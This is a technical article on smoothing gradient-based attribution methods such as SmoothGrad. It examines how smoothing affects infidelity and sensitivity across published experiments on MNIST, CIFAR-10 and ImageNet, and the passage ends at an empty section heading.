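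The first term is a SmoothGrad explanation of the black image. The second adds a multiple of the digit itself to account for most of the remaining difference in output. (Yeh and colleagues do not give this formula, but it follows from their Proposition 2.1 and Stein's lemma.)

Wherever x is black, the second term is zero, so a background pixel's ideal score is the same in every image explained for the same label. This is consistent with Yeh and colleagues' observation that their optimal explanations on MNIST highlight black regions where more brightness would raise the score, such as the area above a 6.

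The formula suggests another reason why moderate smoothing does well on this test. The plain gradient at x depends on which units are active for that exact digit, while the test mostly measures the model's behaviour around a black image. Averaging removes some of the detail specific to x. But it isn't designed to find the optimum, and the radius with the lowest infidelity in the sweep isn't necessarily a good estimate of σ or a suitable radius for another test.

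### When the base explanation is already good

Smoothing cannot improve an explanation that already has the lowest possible infidelity. At best it leaves the explanation's predictions unchanged, as it does when the model is linear.

Smoothing SmoothGrad a second time is a simple example. Two rounds of Gaussian averaging with width σ are equivalent to one round with width √2σ, because the variances add. If the first round's width was optimal for the test, the second round brings the total width to the break-even point of the √2 rule and undoes nearly all of the gain. For the rippled line at σ = 0.05, the second round removes 78% of the gain.

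Smoothing can also raise the infidelity of integrated gradients when a fixed baseline is the only test perturbation, because it disturbs completeness. For the maximum of two features at (1, 0.95), smoothing with a radius of 0.2 raises infidelity from 0 to 0.002.

### When there are too few samples

Smoothing helps on average only if sampling error adds less infidelity than exact smoothing removes. For the rippled line with τ = σ = 0.05, two samples are enough, but a single sample gives an expected infidelity of 0.000081, worse than the plain gradient's 0.000055. At τ = 0.07, close to the break-even point, it takes 20 samples to do better than the plain gradient.

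Wider kernels usually need more samples. Agarwal and colleagues compared noise variances of 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on the task of predicting bankruptcy among Polish companies. With the smaller variances, SmoothGrad needed fewer samples before its explanations of similar companies agreed. Their theorem that wider smoothing makes explanations more stable applies to the exact average. In practice, widening the kernel without adding samples can make an explanation less stable. The number of samples needed also depends on the model. SmoothGrad converged more slowly for a version of the network with 86% accuracy than for one with 96%.

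### When noise creates invalid inputs

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced AdaptGrad in *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*. They added noise with a standard deviation of 20% of the pixel range to 1,000 ImageNet images, and every noisy image had some values outside that range.

Whether this matters depends on the test. Suppose a model computes f(x) = |x| for a pixel whose valid values run from 0 to 1. On valid inputs this is just x, so the gradient of 1 at x = 0.05 predicts every valid change exactly. A uniform kernel of radius 0.2 also averages over negative values, where the gradient is −1. This lowers the score to 0.25, which mispredicts valid changes because it includes the model's behaviour on invalid inputs.

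However, if the test perturbation is also Gaussian noise around x, it produces the same out-of-range inputs, and an explanation that ignores them predicts the test results less accurately. Out-of-range samples hurt when the test stays within the range, such as when it replaces features with valid baseline values.

AdaptGrad addresses this by giving each pixel its own noise level. At the recommended setting, the standard deviation is the distance to the nearer end of the range divided by 2.24. A mid-grey pixel gets noise of 22% of the range, slightly more than SmoothGrad's 20%, and a fully black or white pixel gets none. Between 1.25% and 2.5% of the noisy values for any other pixel are then invalid. (Zhou and colleagues set out to allow 5%, but their formula is stricter than necessary.)

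This method has drawbacks. Most MNIST pixels are black and would get no noise. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the method may leave more of the original gradient noise. The kernel is also no longer shift-invariant, so the guarantees that depend on this, including Theorem 4.1, don't apply.

The published results don't show whether avoiding invalid inputs makes explanations more faithful. On VGG16, an image classifier, the plain gradient scored 0.542 on a measure of how concentrated the heat map is, SmoothGrad scored 0.533 and AdaptGrad scored 0.561. Concentrated maps are easier to read, but they can still misrepresent what the model does. The paper reporting these scores does not measure infidelity or max-sensitivity. AdaptGrad changes both the amount of noise on each pixel and the share of invalid values, so the comparison cannot separate the two effects.

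An input can also be unrealistic even when every value is valid. A photograph covered in faint static is a valid image, but a model that has never seen one in training may respond to it oddly. Tabular data has the same problem. Agarwal and colleagues scaled each feature to a standard deviation of 1 and used noise of the same size in their main experiments. With company data, a noisy copy then typically differs from the original as much as a real company differs from the average one, and the noise ignores relationships between features, such as sales and profit. There is less evidence about this kind of harm than about out-of-range values. An easy check is to compare the model's output at x with its average output over the noisy copies. If the two are very different, the smoothed gradient describes a function that doesn't match the model even at x.

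### When features are discrete

For a feature that can only be 0 or 1, Gaussian noise produces inputs that have no meaning. The functions b and b² are equal at 0 and 1, so they are the same model of such a feature, and switching the feature off lowers the output by 1 in both. But their gradients at b = 1 are 1 and 2, and averaging over symmetric noise leaves both gradients unchanged at every width. SmoothGrad therefore gives the two functions different explanations.

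Han and colleagues conclude that methods based on continuous noise are invalid for binary and other discrete inputs. They recommend LIME, KernelSHAP or occlusion (which removes one feature at a time) for binary features. For features with several discrete values, they find none of the eight methods suitable and propose designing new ones that use discrete noise. Agarwal and colleagues avoided the problem by dropping the categorical features from both of their real datasets, so their results provide little evidence about typical tables of customer or patient data.

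Kernel smoothing itself is still possible in such cases. The kernel can vary only the continuous features, and the base explanation can be one that doesn't need gradients, such as KernelSHAP. The variance formula for infidelity still holds because it works for any non-negative weights that add up to one.

### How researchers choose the width

Many researchers still choose the width by eye. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) applies SmoothGrad to maps that show which pixels of a training image influenced a prediction. It uses noise of 5–20% of the input range and about 50 samples, based on the original SmoothGrad recommendations and a visual comparison of settings. In *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024), Zhou, Ma and colleagues observe that such choices are heuristic and lack theoretical guidance.

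*On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* (2025) proposes a rule for automatically choosing the noise level in a version of SmoothGrad that averages squared gradients. The rule treats the model as a mixture of slow and fast waves and picks the noise level at which the explanation has the highest cosine similarity to that mixture. It can set the level for a whole dataset, for each image or for each pixel. This removes an arbitrary choice that, according to the paper, leads to inconsistent explanations. But the rule does not take the test perturbation into account, so the chosen level need not minimise infidelity for any particular test. Squared gradients also lack signs, which are needed to compute infidelity.

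A direct alternative is to measure infidelity at several widths:

1. Choose the test perturbation first. It should represent the changes that the explanation is supposed to predict, such as the removal of an object or a small measurement error. Changing it after seeing the results would allow almost any width to win.
2. Set aside some inputs for the final check, and use the rest for tuning. Han and colleagues recommend separate training, validation and test sets of perturbations when fitting an explanation, because it is easy to overfit to a small number of them. The same applies to choosing a width.
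3. List the candidate widths, including zero. For Gaussian test noise, 0, σ/2, σ, √2σ and 2σ are enough to start with. For other tests, the candidates can run from 1% to 40% of the input range, each double the last or nearly so.
4. Compute the smoothed explanation of each tuning input at each width, with the number of samples that will be available in normal use. Multiplying one set of standard noise vectors by each width makes the comparison less noisy than drawing new ones. Check how many noisy values are invalid.
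5. Compare each width with the unsmoothed explanation on the same inputs and perturbations. Record the average difference in infidelity and the share of inputs for which smoothing made it worse, since a good average can hide many failures.
6. Among the widths whose infidelity is close to the lowest, choose the one with the lowest max-sensitivity. If zero has the lowest infidelity by a clear margin, don't smooth.
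7. Measure both quantities once on the inputs set aside in step 2, with new perturbations and new smoothing noise.

Tuning the width takes a moderate amount of compute. With 50 tuning images, four non-zero widths and 200 samples per image at each width, smoothing the gradient takes 40,000 gradient calls. Evaluating infidelity with 1,000 perturbations per image adds 50,000 runs of the model. All widths can share these runs because the model's outputs on the perturbed inputs do not depend on the explanation.

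Reusing gradients from one kernel width for another could reduce computation further. The formula in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* allows samples to come from a distribution other than the kernel, and reweights them to correct for the difference. This works for tabular data with few features: narrowing a Gaussian kernel by 10% reduces the effective sample size by about a quarter when there are 15 features. But the same change reduces it by a factor of nearly two million for the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, so each width needs its own gradients there.

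If infidelity is unexpectedly high at the larger widths, sampling error may be the cause. You can check this by splitting the noisy copies into two halves and computing a separate smoothed explanation from each. For every test perturbation, you multiply the two explanations' prediction errors together instead of squaring one of them, then average the products. The halves are independent, so their sampling errors cancel on average, and the result estimates the infidelity that unlimited samples would give. If that estimate is low, more samples will help, but if it is still high, the kernel is too wide for the test.

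## What happened to the two measures on real networks?

Yeh and colleagues tested smoothing on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They compared the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation with versions smoothed using a uniform kernel of radius 0.2 and 200 samples. For each image, they estimated infidelity from 1,000 test perturbations and max-sensitivity from 50 random shifts of up to 0.1 per pixel, then averaged the results over 50 images. They tested global scores on all three datasets but local scores only on MNIST, because they thought single-pixel changes were more meaningful in greyscale than in colour.

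| Images and type of score | Base explanation | Max-sensitivity, before → after smoothing | Infidelity, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, local | Gradient | 0.86 → 0.23 | 4.12 → 1.84 |
| MNIST, global | Gradient | 0.56 → 0.28 | 2.38 → 1.89 |
| CIFAR-10, global | Gradient | 1.15 → 1.15 | 15.99 → 13.94 |
| CIFAR-10, global | Integrated gradients | 1.08 → 0.90 | 16.03 → 15.90 |
| ImageNet, global | Gradient | 1.16 → 0.59 | 0.25 → 0.24 |
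| ImageNet, global | Guided backpropagation | 1.09 → 0.41 | 0.15 → 0.15 |

The full experiment has twelve comparisons, covering three base explanations in four settings. Smoothing lowered sensitivity and infidelity in eleven comparisons each. The gradient's sensitivity on CIFAR-10 and guided backpropagation's infidelity on ImageNet were unchanged to two decimal places.

Yeh and colleagues slightly overstate this when they describe it as an improvement in both measures "for all base explanations across all datasets". In their introduction they claim it only for "most cases", and Sarpong and Commey write that smoothing "often improves both". *What Makes a Good Explanation?* (2022), a review of the properties people want from explanations, contrasts the 2019 result with work by Bansal and colleagues, which it cites to warn that averaging over a region can drastically reduce faithfulness. The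 infidelity results at a radius of 0.2 show no sign of such a drop.

The improvements differ greatly in size, and a large gain on one measure doesn't reliably come with a large gain on the other. For local scores on MNIST, smoothing cut the gradient's sensitivity by 73% and its infidelity by 55%. On ImageNet, it halved the gradient's sensitivity, but infidelity fell only from 0.25 to 0.24, which given rounding could be a drop of anywhere from almost nothing to 8%. On CIFAR-10, the gradient's infidelity fell by 13% and its sensitivity didn't change.

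The twelve comparisons are also less independent than they look. Guided backpropagation should give different results from the gradient, and on ImageNet it does. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, however, the two methods have nearly the same sensitivity and infidelity, both before and after smoothing. For local scores on MNIST, smoothing lowered guided backpropagation's sensitivity from 0.85 to 0.23 and its infidelity from 4.13 to 1.84, almost the same as for the gradient. Guided backpropagation's results on these two datasets therefore add little to the evidence from the gradient.

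### Scaling before sensitivity

Yeh and colleagues scaled each explanation to length 1 before measuring sensitivity, so smoothing could not lower sensitivity just by shrinking the scores. Only changes of direction counted, so each sensitivity corresponds to an angle. A distance of 1.15 between two vectors of length 1 means an angle of 70°, and 0.23 means 13°. Two unrelated vectors with thousands of components are usually nearly at right angles, about 1.41 apart. On CIFAR-10, a small change to the image therefore turned the gradient most of the way to a right angle, and smoothing didn't help.

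Since Theorem 4.1 covers only raw scores, the tie on CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict it, and the improvements elsewhere don't confirm it.

Sampling error may have caused the tie. Suppose each explanation used fresh noise, and the gradients at two noisy copies of the same image had an average cosine similarity of 0.0026. Two averages of 200 such gradients would still be about 1.15 apart after scaling, even if the exact smoothed gradient didn't change. With 2,000 gradients, the distance would fall to about 0.57. Alternatively, this network's exact smoothed gradient may change direction quickly enough to cause the tie. Repeating the test with more samples would distinguish between these causes.

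### Scaling before infidelity

For infidelity, Yeh and colleagues scaled each explanation optimally, which means multiplying it by whatever factor gives the lowest score. Write p for the fall in output that the explanation predicts and g for the actual fall. The best factor is E[pg]/E[p²], and the infidelity that remains is

E[g²] (1 − ρ²), where ρ² = E[pg]² / (E[p²] E[g²]).

Here ρ is a correlation between predicted and actual falls, computed without subtracting their means. Optimal scaling therefore makes infidelity close to the correlation test of Ancona and colleagues.

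The maximum of two features shows how much scaling can matter. At (1, 0.95), under the feature-removal test, smoothing with a radius of 0.2 lowered the gradient's infidelity by 50%, from 0.301 to 0.151. Much of the gradient's error was in its size, and multiplying the gradient by 0.525 lowers its infidelity to 0.150 without any smoothing. When both explanations are optimally scaled, smoothing lowers infidelity by only 32%, from 0.150 to 0.103, entirely because it improves the proportions between the two scores.

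Theorem 4.2 concerns unscaled infidelity, so the published figures, which use scaled explanations, don't test it directly either. Few users would see those explanations, because finding the best scaling factor requires running the model on the test perturbations.

Optimal scaling also puts a ceiling on infidelity. Because the scaling factor can be zero, no explanation can score worse than E[g²], the infidelity of a map of zeros. The ceiling on CIFAR-10 must therefore be at least 16.03, the highest score there. The three unsmoothed gradient-based methods all scored between 15.99 and 16.03, which suggests that they were close to the ceiling and predicted almost nothing about the effect of removing a patch. KernelSHAP scored 5.78, so a large part of that effect was predictable. On this reading, smoothing raised the share of the mean squared fall that the gradient explained from almost none to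 about 13%. For local scores on MNIST, the same reasoning implies that the smoothed gradient explained at least 55%.

Publishing the score of an uninformative map would make such inferences unnecessary. *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) did this with constant maps, in a test of explanations for a detector of AI-made images. Over 184 images, the constant maps had an infidelity of about 1.1 to 1.2, while integrated gradients scored 3.31 and two other gradient-based methods scored 2.14 and 1.22. The three methods had max-sensitivities between 0.91 and 1.09, and the constant maps had zero. None of these explanations was smoothed, but the comparison shows that smoothing could improve both measures and still leave an explanation less faithful than a map that ignores the image. This would happen if, for example, smoothing lowered the sensitivity of integrated gradients and reduced its infidelity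 from 3.31 to 2.

### Loose ends in the 2019 figures

An appendix to the 2019 paper repeats the global MNIST test. KernelSHAP has exactly the same scores as in the main table, and the gradient's infidelity is similar (2.42 before smoothing and 1.88 after). But the gradient's sensitivity falls from 2.32 to 1.82, whereas in the main table it falls from 0.56 to 0.28. A sensitivity of 2.32 is impossible for explanations scaled to length 1, because two vectors of that length can't be more than 2 apart, so these rows of the appendix must use a different scaling, or none. Smoothing lowers the gradient's sensitivity by 22% in the appendix and by 50% in the main table. For integrated gradients in the appendix, smoothing hardly changes infidelity, which goes from 1.78 to 1.77.

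The radius is also open to question. In the published reviews of Yeh and colleagues' paper, a referee read the radius sweep on MNIST as favouring a value of around 1, and suggested that a radius larger than 0.2 might give a fairer comparison. If the referee is right, the local MNIST row understates the benefit of smoothing. The sweep covered only local gradients on MNIST, so it doesn't show which radius suits colour photographs.

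A bigger problem is that the 2019 table has no error bars. With only 50 images per average, a difference of 0.01 could easily be due to chance. Readers also can't tell whether smoothing helped most images a little or a few images a lot.

### Later measurements on ImageNet

Satkiewicz, Corizzo and Pietroń (2025), in *Pulling Back the Curtain on Deep Networks*, measured the sensitivity and infidelity of smoothed and unsmoothed explanations on 1,000 ImageNet images, and reported how much the scores varied between images. They tested two convolutional networks, ResNet50 and VGG11, and a vision transformer, PVT, using Quantus, a library for evaluating explanations.

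Their protocol resembles the 2019 one. The infidelity test replaces square patches with random values and scales each explanation optimally, but it scores the gradient itself, a local explanation. Max-sensitivity is the change in the explanation divided by the length of the original explanation, so it reflects changes in length as well as direction. The input shifts are about a tenth as large as in 2019, after adjusting for the different pixel scale.

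Satkiewicz and colleagues smoothed both the gradient and their own method, SoftPullback. SoftPullback leaves the forward pass unchanged, but on the backward pass it replaces each ReLU's on-off switch with a gradual one, so units just below the threshold still contribute.

| Network | Base explanation | Max-sensitivity, before → after smoothing | Infidelity, before → after smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
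| ResNet50 | Gradient | 0.95 → 0.64 | 83.3 → 66.9 |
| VGG11 | Gradient | 0.90 → 0.78 | 100.1 → 52.0 |
| PVT | Gradient | 1.03 → 0.57 | 8.91 → 8.80 |
| ResNet50 | SoftPullback | 0.12 → 0.22 | 5.99 → 8.12 |
| VGG11 | SoftPullback | 0.21 → 0.40 | 16.3 → 14.0 |
| PVT | SoftPullback | 1.07 → 0.52 | 6.26 → 4.97 |

Smoothing the gradient again lowers both sensitivity and infidelity on the two convolutional networks. Infidelity falls by 16.4 on ResNet50 and by 48.0 on VGG11. If the smoothed and unsmoothed scores are treated as independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 2.8 and 4.1, so the falls are unlikely to be due to chance.

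On PVT, a transformer, smoothing made explanations much more stable but hardly more faithful, as it had on ImageNet in 2019. It nearly halved the gradient's sensitivity but lowered infidelity by only 0.12, with a standard error of about 0.34. The smoothed and unsmoothed scores come from the same images, so the uncertainty is probably smaller than that, and an image-by-image comparison might show a small but real gain. The confidence intervals that Satkiewicz and colleagues publish are for replacing gradients with pullbacks, not for smoothing.

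The same data give some idea of how uncertain the 2019 averages are. On ResNet50, the standard deviation of the gradient's infidelity across images is about 82% of its mean. If the 2019 ImageNet scores varied as much, an average over 50 images would have a standard error of about 12%, three times the reported fall of 4%. The fall could still be reliable if it was consistent from image to image, but the published averages can't show that.

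The two measures also moved in opposite directions when the averaging included the network's weights. FusionGrad, which adds noise to the weights as well as to the input, had lower infidelity but higher sensitivity than SmoothGrad on all three networks. Its infidelity was 58.5 on ResNet50, 38.7 on VGG11 and 6.67 on PVT. On VGG11, its sensitivity of 0.96 was also higher than the plain gradient's.

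### When the base explanation is already smooth

Smoothing SoftPullback made both measures worse on ResNet50, where infidelity rose by 2.13, nearly six times the standard error of that change. On VGG11, sensitivity almost doubled and infidelity fell by only 1.6 standard errors. On PVT, both measures clearly improved.

A likely reason is that SoftPullback is already a kind of smoothed explanation on the first two networks. Its gradual switch is the average of the ordinary on–off switch when Gaussian noise is added to the unit's input, which is how Satkiewicz and colleagues motivate it. They apply no extra softening to PVT, so its explanations are about as unstable as the gradient before smoothing, and smoothing can improve them more. Smoothing SmoothGrad a second time can likewise undo most of the gain from the first smoothing.

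The doubling of sensitivity on ResNet50 doesn't necessarily violate Theorem 4.1. The theorem's limit depends on the base explanation at noisy images, where SoftPullback may be less stable than at clean ones. Sampling error, which the theorem leaves out, could also account for the whole effect. Smoothing took about 42 times as long as a single SoftPullback, which suggests it used roughly 42 samples. If each explanation used fresh noise, and SoftPullbacks at two noisy copies of an image had a cosine similarity of about 0.5, two averages of 42 would differ by about 22% of their length even at the same image. That error is small compared with a base sensitivity of 0.95, but larger than a base sensitivity of 0.12.

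### More evidence on sensitivity than on infidelity

*Playing the network backward* (2026), which proposes an attribution method based on game theory, also reports sensitivity figures. The plain gradient had a max-sensitivity of 1.448 (interval 1.365 to 1.535). SmoothGrad with 50 samples scored 0.726 with noise of 10% of the pixel range and 0.735 with noise of 15%. Both intervals lie far below the gradient's, so SmoothGrad clearly lowered sensitivity in this test, by about half. The intervals for the two noise levels overlap, so more noise brought no measurable gain in stability. Because both used 50 samples, the wider kernel's extra sampling error may have offset its benefit. The comparison includes no infidelity scores, so it supports only the part of the 2019 claim about sensitivity.

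An explanation can be unstable even when it is computed from many noisy gradients. VarGrad uses such gradients but scores each feature by their variance instead of their mean. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026), a benchmark of attribution methods on convolutional networks and vision transformers, reports a max-sensitivity for VarGrad of 0.86 on one transformer, PVT-v2, and 73.5 on another, Swin-B. It attributes the higher figure to a few images with extreme gradient variance, which dominate an average taken from a single random seed.

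It also hypothesizes that noise pushes parts of the image across the borders of the windows that Swin-B uses to divide it. This seems doubtful, because additive noise changes the values of pixels without moving them, and the window borders are fixed. A few extreme images are a more plausible explanation, which is a reason to publish medians or the full spread of scores alongside the averages, especially when a test uses as few as 50 images.

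## Do other tests of faithfulness agree?

Infidelity is one of several ways to define faithfulness precisely. *What Makes a Good Explanation?* separates measures that compare an explanation's predictions with the model's, as infidelity does, from tests of whether an explanation misses important features or flags unimportant ones. If smoothing makes explanations more faithful in general, tests that don't use infidelity should show a benefit too. The published results are mixed, and several come from tests that measure something else.

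### Can people tell what the model relies on?

Yeh and colleagues ran a small human study with two models, knowing which part of the input each one relied on. They made pictures with a photograph of a bird or a frog in one half and a caption in the other. The first model relied on the photograph, with 90% accuracy from the photograph alone and 50% from the caption alone. To train the second, they swapped the photograph for one of a random class 60% of the time. That model learned to rely on the caption, with 98% accuracy from the caption alone and 50% from the photograph alone.

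Sixteen people then looked at a picture, a model's prediction and an explanation, and judged which half the model had used. Guessing would be right half the time. Each person did eight tasks, one for each combination of two models and four explanations, so each explanation received 32 judgments.

| Explanation | Infidelity | Share of correct answers | Correct answers out of 32 |
|---|---|---|---|
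| Gradient | 0.55 | 0.47 | 15 |
| Smoothed gradient | 0.38 | 0.50 | 16 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.53 | 17 |
| Infidelity-optimal explanation | 0.00 | 0.88 | 28 |

Yeh and colleagues conclude that infidelity generally agrees with human judgment, and the two rankings match. But when smoothing cut the gradient's infidelity by 31%, people gave one more correct answer and were still at chance. With 32 judgments, the margin of error is about 17 percentage points either way. Reliably detecting a difference of three points would take about 4,000 judgments per explanation.

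The infidelity-optimal explanation clearly helped, since guessing would produce 28 or more correct answers about once in 100,000 tries. But it had a large advantage. The test perturbation removed either the left or the right half of the picture, so zero infidelity only requires the scores in each half to add up to the fall in output when that half is removed. These scores in effect gave participants almost exactly what they had to work out. The result shows that low infidelity is useful when the test perturbation matches the user's question, but it is little evidence about whether a reduction from 0.55 to 0.38 is useful.

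Lower infidelity also might not help a viewer, because infidelity here depends on the sum of the scores in each half, but people see how bright each half looks. If large positive and negative scores cancel, a half can look important even though the explanation predicts that removing it would change nothing. Yeh and colleagues' examples include heat maps that highlight both halves, or the half that the model ignores.

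### Does the explanation change when the model does?

Adebayo and colleagues proposed a test that needs no human judges. It replaces some of a network's trained weights with random ones and checks whether the explanation changes. An explanation that stays the same can't reflect what the network learned in those weights. Yeh and colleagues randomised the final layer of a ResNet-50 and calculated the rank correlation between the explanations of the original and randomised networks.

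For signed scores, smoothing lowered the correlation from 0.17 to 0.10 for the gradient and from 0.18 to 0.16 for integrated gradients. This is an improvement, because a lower correlation means that the explanation depends more on the trained layer. For absolute scores, smoothing raised the correlation from 0.57 to 0.62 for the gradient and from 0.61 to 0.62 for integrated gradients, so the smoothed maps highlight slightly more similar places in the two networks.

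High correlations between absolute scores can come from the image alone. Global scores multiply the gradient by the pixel values, so black pixels score zero in any network. Suppose half of an image is black, the other half is uniformly bright, and two networks have unrelated gradients with random signs. The rank correlation between their maps is 0 for signed scores and about 0.86 for absolute ones. Yeh and colleagues also observe that gradient-based maps tend to focus on bright objects. Smoothing may raise the absolute correlation by averaging away fluctuations that differ between the networks and leaving more of what they share, including the image and every layer except the last.

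Neither change is strong evidence about faithfulness. Random scores generated from the network's weights would pass the check with a correlation near zero while explaining nothing. The signed correlations also don't follow the order of infidelity. The infidelity-optimal explanation for square patches has far lower infidelity on ImageNet than the smoothed gradient, but its signed correlation is higher, at 0.13 compared with 0.10. Its correlation for absolute scores is by far the lowest, at 0.28, which Yeh and colleagues cite in its favour.

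### Removing the top-ranked pixels and retraining

A common test of an explanation is to delete the pixels it ranks highest and see how far the model's accuracy falls. But the altered images look unlike anything the model saw in training, which could reduce accuracy by itself. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, deal with this by training new models on the altered images. They call the method ROAR, for "remove and retrain":

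1. Rank the pixels of every training and test image with the explanation being tested.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average value of each colour channel.
3. Train a ResNet-50 from scratch on the altered training images, five times for each setting.
4. Measure accuracy on the altered test images. A better ranking should cause a larger drop.

The experiments used three sets of photographs (ImageNet, Birdsnap and Food 101) and two controls that ignore the model, a random ranking and an edge detector. On ImageNet, removing a random 90% of pixels cut accuracy from 76.68% to 0.5% without retraining, but only to 63.53% when the model was retrained. Most of the drop without retraining therefore came from the images looking unlike the training data.

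The gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than the random ranking, at every level of removal and on all three datasets. With SmoothGrad, their rankings were still worse than random, and those of the gradient and integrated gradients were worse than without smoothing. Two variants did far better than random with every base explanation: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares each noisy explanation before averaging, and VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy explanations.

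These three ways of combining noisy gradients are closely related. For any one score g,

average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g.

The left-hand side is SmoothGrad-Squared, the last term is VarGrad, and the average of g is SmoothGrad. Hooker and colleagues report that for many images the average gradient is much smaller than the average squared gradient, so the two successful variants are nearly the same. For these images, both mostly measure the fluctuations that SmoothGrad averages away.

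For f(x) = |x| at zero, SmoothGrad gives 0 and both variants give 1. A score of 1 is better for showing whether the feature matters, because any change to x changes the output, but 0 is better for predicting how the output will respond. Under Gaussian test noise with standard deviation σ, a score of 0 has an infidelity of σ². A score of 1 has 2σ², because it implies that the output falls when x moves in one direction, when it actually rises in both. ROAR and infidelity can therefore rank two explanations in opposite orders without either test being wrong.

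Some details of the experiment also put SmoothGrad at a disadvantage. Smilkov and colleagues saw little change beyond 50 samples, but Hooker and colleagues averaged only 15. If a pixel's average gradient is a tenth of the standard deviation of its noisy gradients, the sampling error with 15 samples is about 2.6 times the average. The treatment of signs may matter too. Squaring a single explanation, with no averaging, lifted the base methods slightly above random. Squaring doesn't change the order of absolute scores, so the unsquared rankings probably kept the signs and put strongly negative pixels last, although combining colour channels could also have changed the order. Ranking pixels by the absolute value of a well-sampled average would separate these effects from the effect of smoothing.

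There are also objections to the benchmark as a whole:

- *The retrained model is a different model.* Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the related problem of redundancy. If two features carry the same information and the original model uses only one, an explanation that correctly picks it out gets no credit, because the new model can learn to use the other. They expect a sharp drop in accuracy once all the redundant features are gone, and test several levels of removal partly for this reason.
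- *The deleted pixels can give away the answer.* *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization* (2019) points out that the retrained model can use the positions of the missing pixels as a clue. An explanation that traces a bird precisely leaves a bird-shaped hole, which could keep accuracy high and make a good explanation look bad.
- *The test may favour smooth heat maps.* In a CIFAR-10 experiment, *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) found that two methods with smooth maps did slightly better than its own method, InputIBA. After the researchers smoothed InputIBA's maps, it performed about as well as the other two.

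The last objection fits what Hooker and colleagues saw: SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects from images, while other methods removed scattered pixels. A network can often infer scattered missing pixels from their neighbours, which is also why Yeh and colleagues chose square patches for their infidelity test. But smoothing a heat map blends the scores of neighbouring pixels in one image, whereas kernel smoothing averages each pixel's scores over many noisy copies of the image. The objection therefore doesn't imply that ROAR should favour SmoothGrad or explain SmoothGrad's poor result.

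### Is there a trade-off after all?

Tan and Tian (2023), in *Robust Explanation for Free or At the Cost of Faithfulness*, argue that an explanation may become less faithful as smoothing makes it more robust, and say they prove that this trade-off exists for SmoothGrad. They also prove that an explanation's robustness depends on the model's robustness, and that combining a non-robust model with a kernel makes its explanations strictly more robust. They support the theory with experiments on six explanation methods and four network architectures.

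The claim that faithfulness *may* fall is compatible with Yeh and colleagues' results, which show infidelity falling at moderate widths and rising at large ones. Tan and Tian describe themselves as the first to introduce the trade-off, but *Building Reliable Explanations of Unreliable Neural Networks* had already argued that making heat maps more robust makes them less accurate. It also shows SmoothGrad maps that it calls "visually plausible but irrelevant to the score".

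Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, put the argument in terms of frequencies. A speckled heat map has a lot of high-frequency content, meaning large differences between neighbouring pixels. They argue that this speckle reflects sharp transitions in the network's own function, which ReLUs help to create. On this view, SmoothGrad explains a smoother surrogate for the model and hides part of what the real model does.

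They measure the loss of faithfulness with an "explanation gap", which is the squared distance between the gradients of the surrogate and the original model, added up over inputs:

gap = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f_k(x)‖² dx.

The plain gradient has a gap of zero by definition, so smoothing cannot lower it, but the gradient can still have high infidelity.

The two measures are nevertheless closely connected. If the test perturbation I is Gaussian noise with a very small standard deviation σ, the fall in output is almost exactly Iᵀ∇f(x), so

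infidelity ≈ E[(Iᵀ(Φ − ∇f(x)))²] = σ² ‖Φ − ∇f(x)‖².

Dividing by σ² and summing over inputs gives the explanation gap. The gap is therefore infidelity for vanishingly small test perturbations, so the results of Mehrpanah and colleagues and of Yeh and colleagues don't conflict. For max(x₁, x₂) at (1, 0.95), smoothing with a radius of 0.2 raises the squared distance from the gradient from 0 to 0.29 but halves infidelity under feature removal. The plain gradient, even with its speckle, is better for finding out how a tiny change to a few pixels would affect the output, while the smoothed one may be better for finding out what happens when an object disappears.

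As a proxy for the gap, Mehrpanah and colleagues use the change in a heat map's expected frequency, which is a weighted average of the frequencies it contains. SmoothGrad lowered the expected frequency by 27% for a small convolutional network with ReLUs, the largest change of the seven methods they compared. The reduction was only about 6% for a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, and less than 1% for a vision transformer. If the proxy is accurate, smoothing produces a much larger gap for some networks than for others.

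But the proxy is a much weaker test than the gap itself. Mirroring a heat map or reversing the sign of every score doesn't change its expected frequency, so either altered map would count as perfectly faithful. Integrated gradients have almost the same expected frequency as the plain gradient on the small ReLU network, although the two methods measure different things. The measurements show that SmoothGrad removes fine detail, but not how much of that detail was useful for predicting the model's behaviour.

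*Saliency strikes back* (2023) introduces FORGrad, which filters high frequencies out of gradient-based explanations, using a cut-off chosen for each combination of explanation method and network. The paper reports that this consistently improves faithfulness. Mehrpanah and colleagues, however, would count the same filtering as a loss, because it moves the explanation away from the gradient.

*Is your explanation stable?* (2022) found that its smoothing method, MeTFA, slightly reduced the faithfulness of some explanations on traditional metrics but significantly increased it on "robust" versions of those metrics, which the paper also proposes. It attributes the difference to MeTFA removing features whose importance isn't stable under perturbation. This resembles the result for Gaussian noise, where the best smoothing width matches the noise in the test. Smoothed explanations tend to do well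 when the test also covers nearby inputs.

Picking a metric after seeing the scores would therefore settle little. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* argues that the choice needs its own justification, based on the explanation's subject, the rules for disclosing it and the purpose of the disclosure. Its case study is a procedure by researchers at the bank Wells Fargo for generating adverse action notices, which tell people why a lender turned them down. An applicant can't change their income by an infinitesimal amount, so a test with realistic changes seems easier to defend here than the explanation gap.

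### How much can one explanation reveal?

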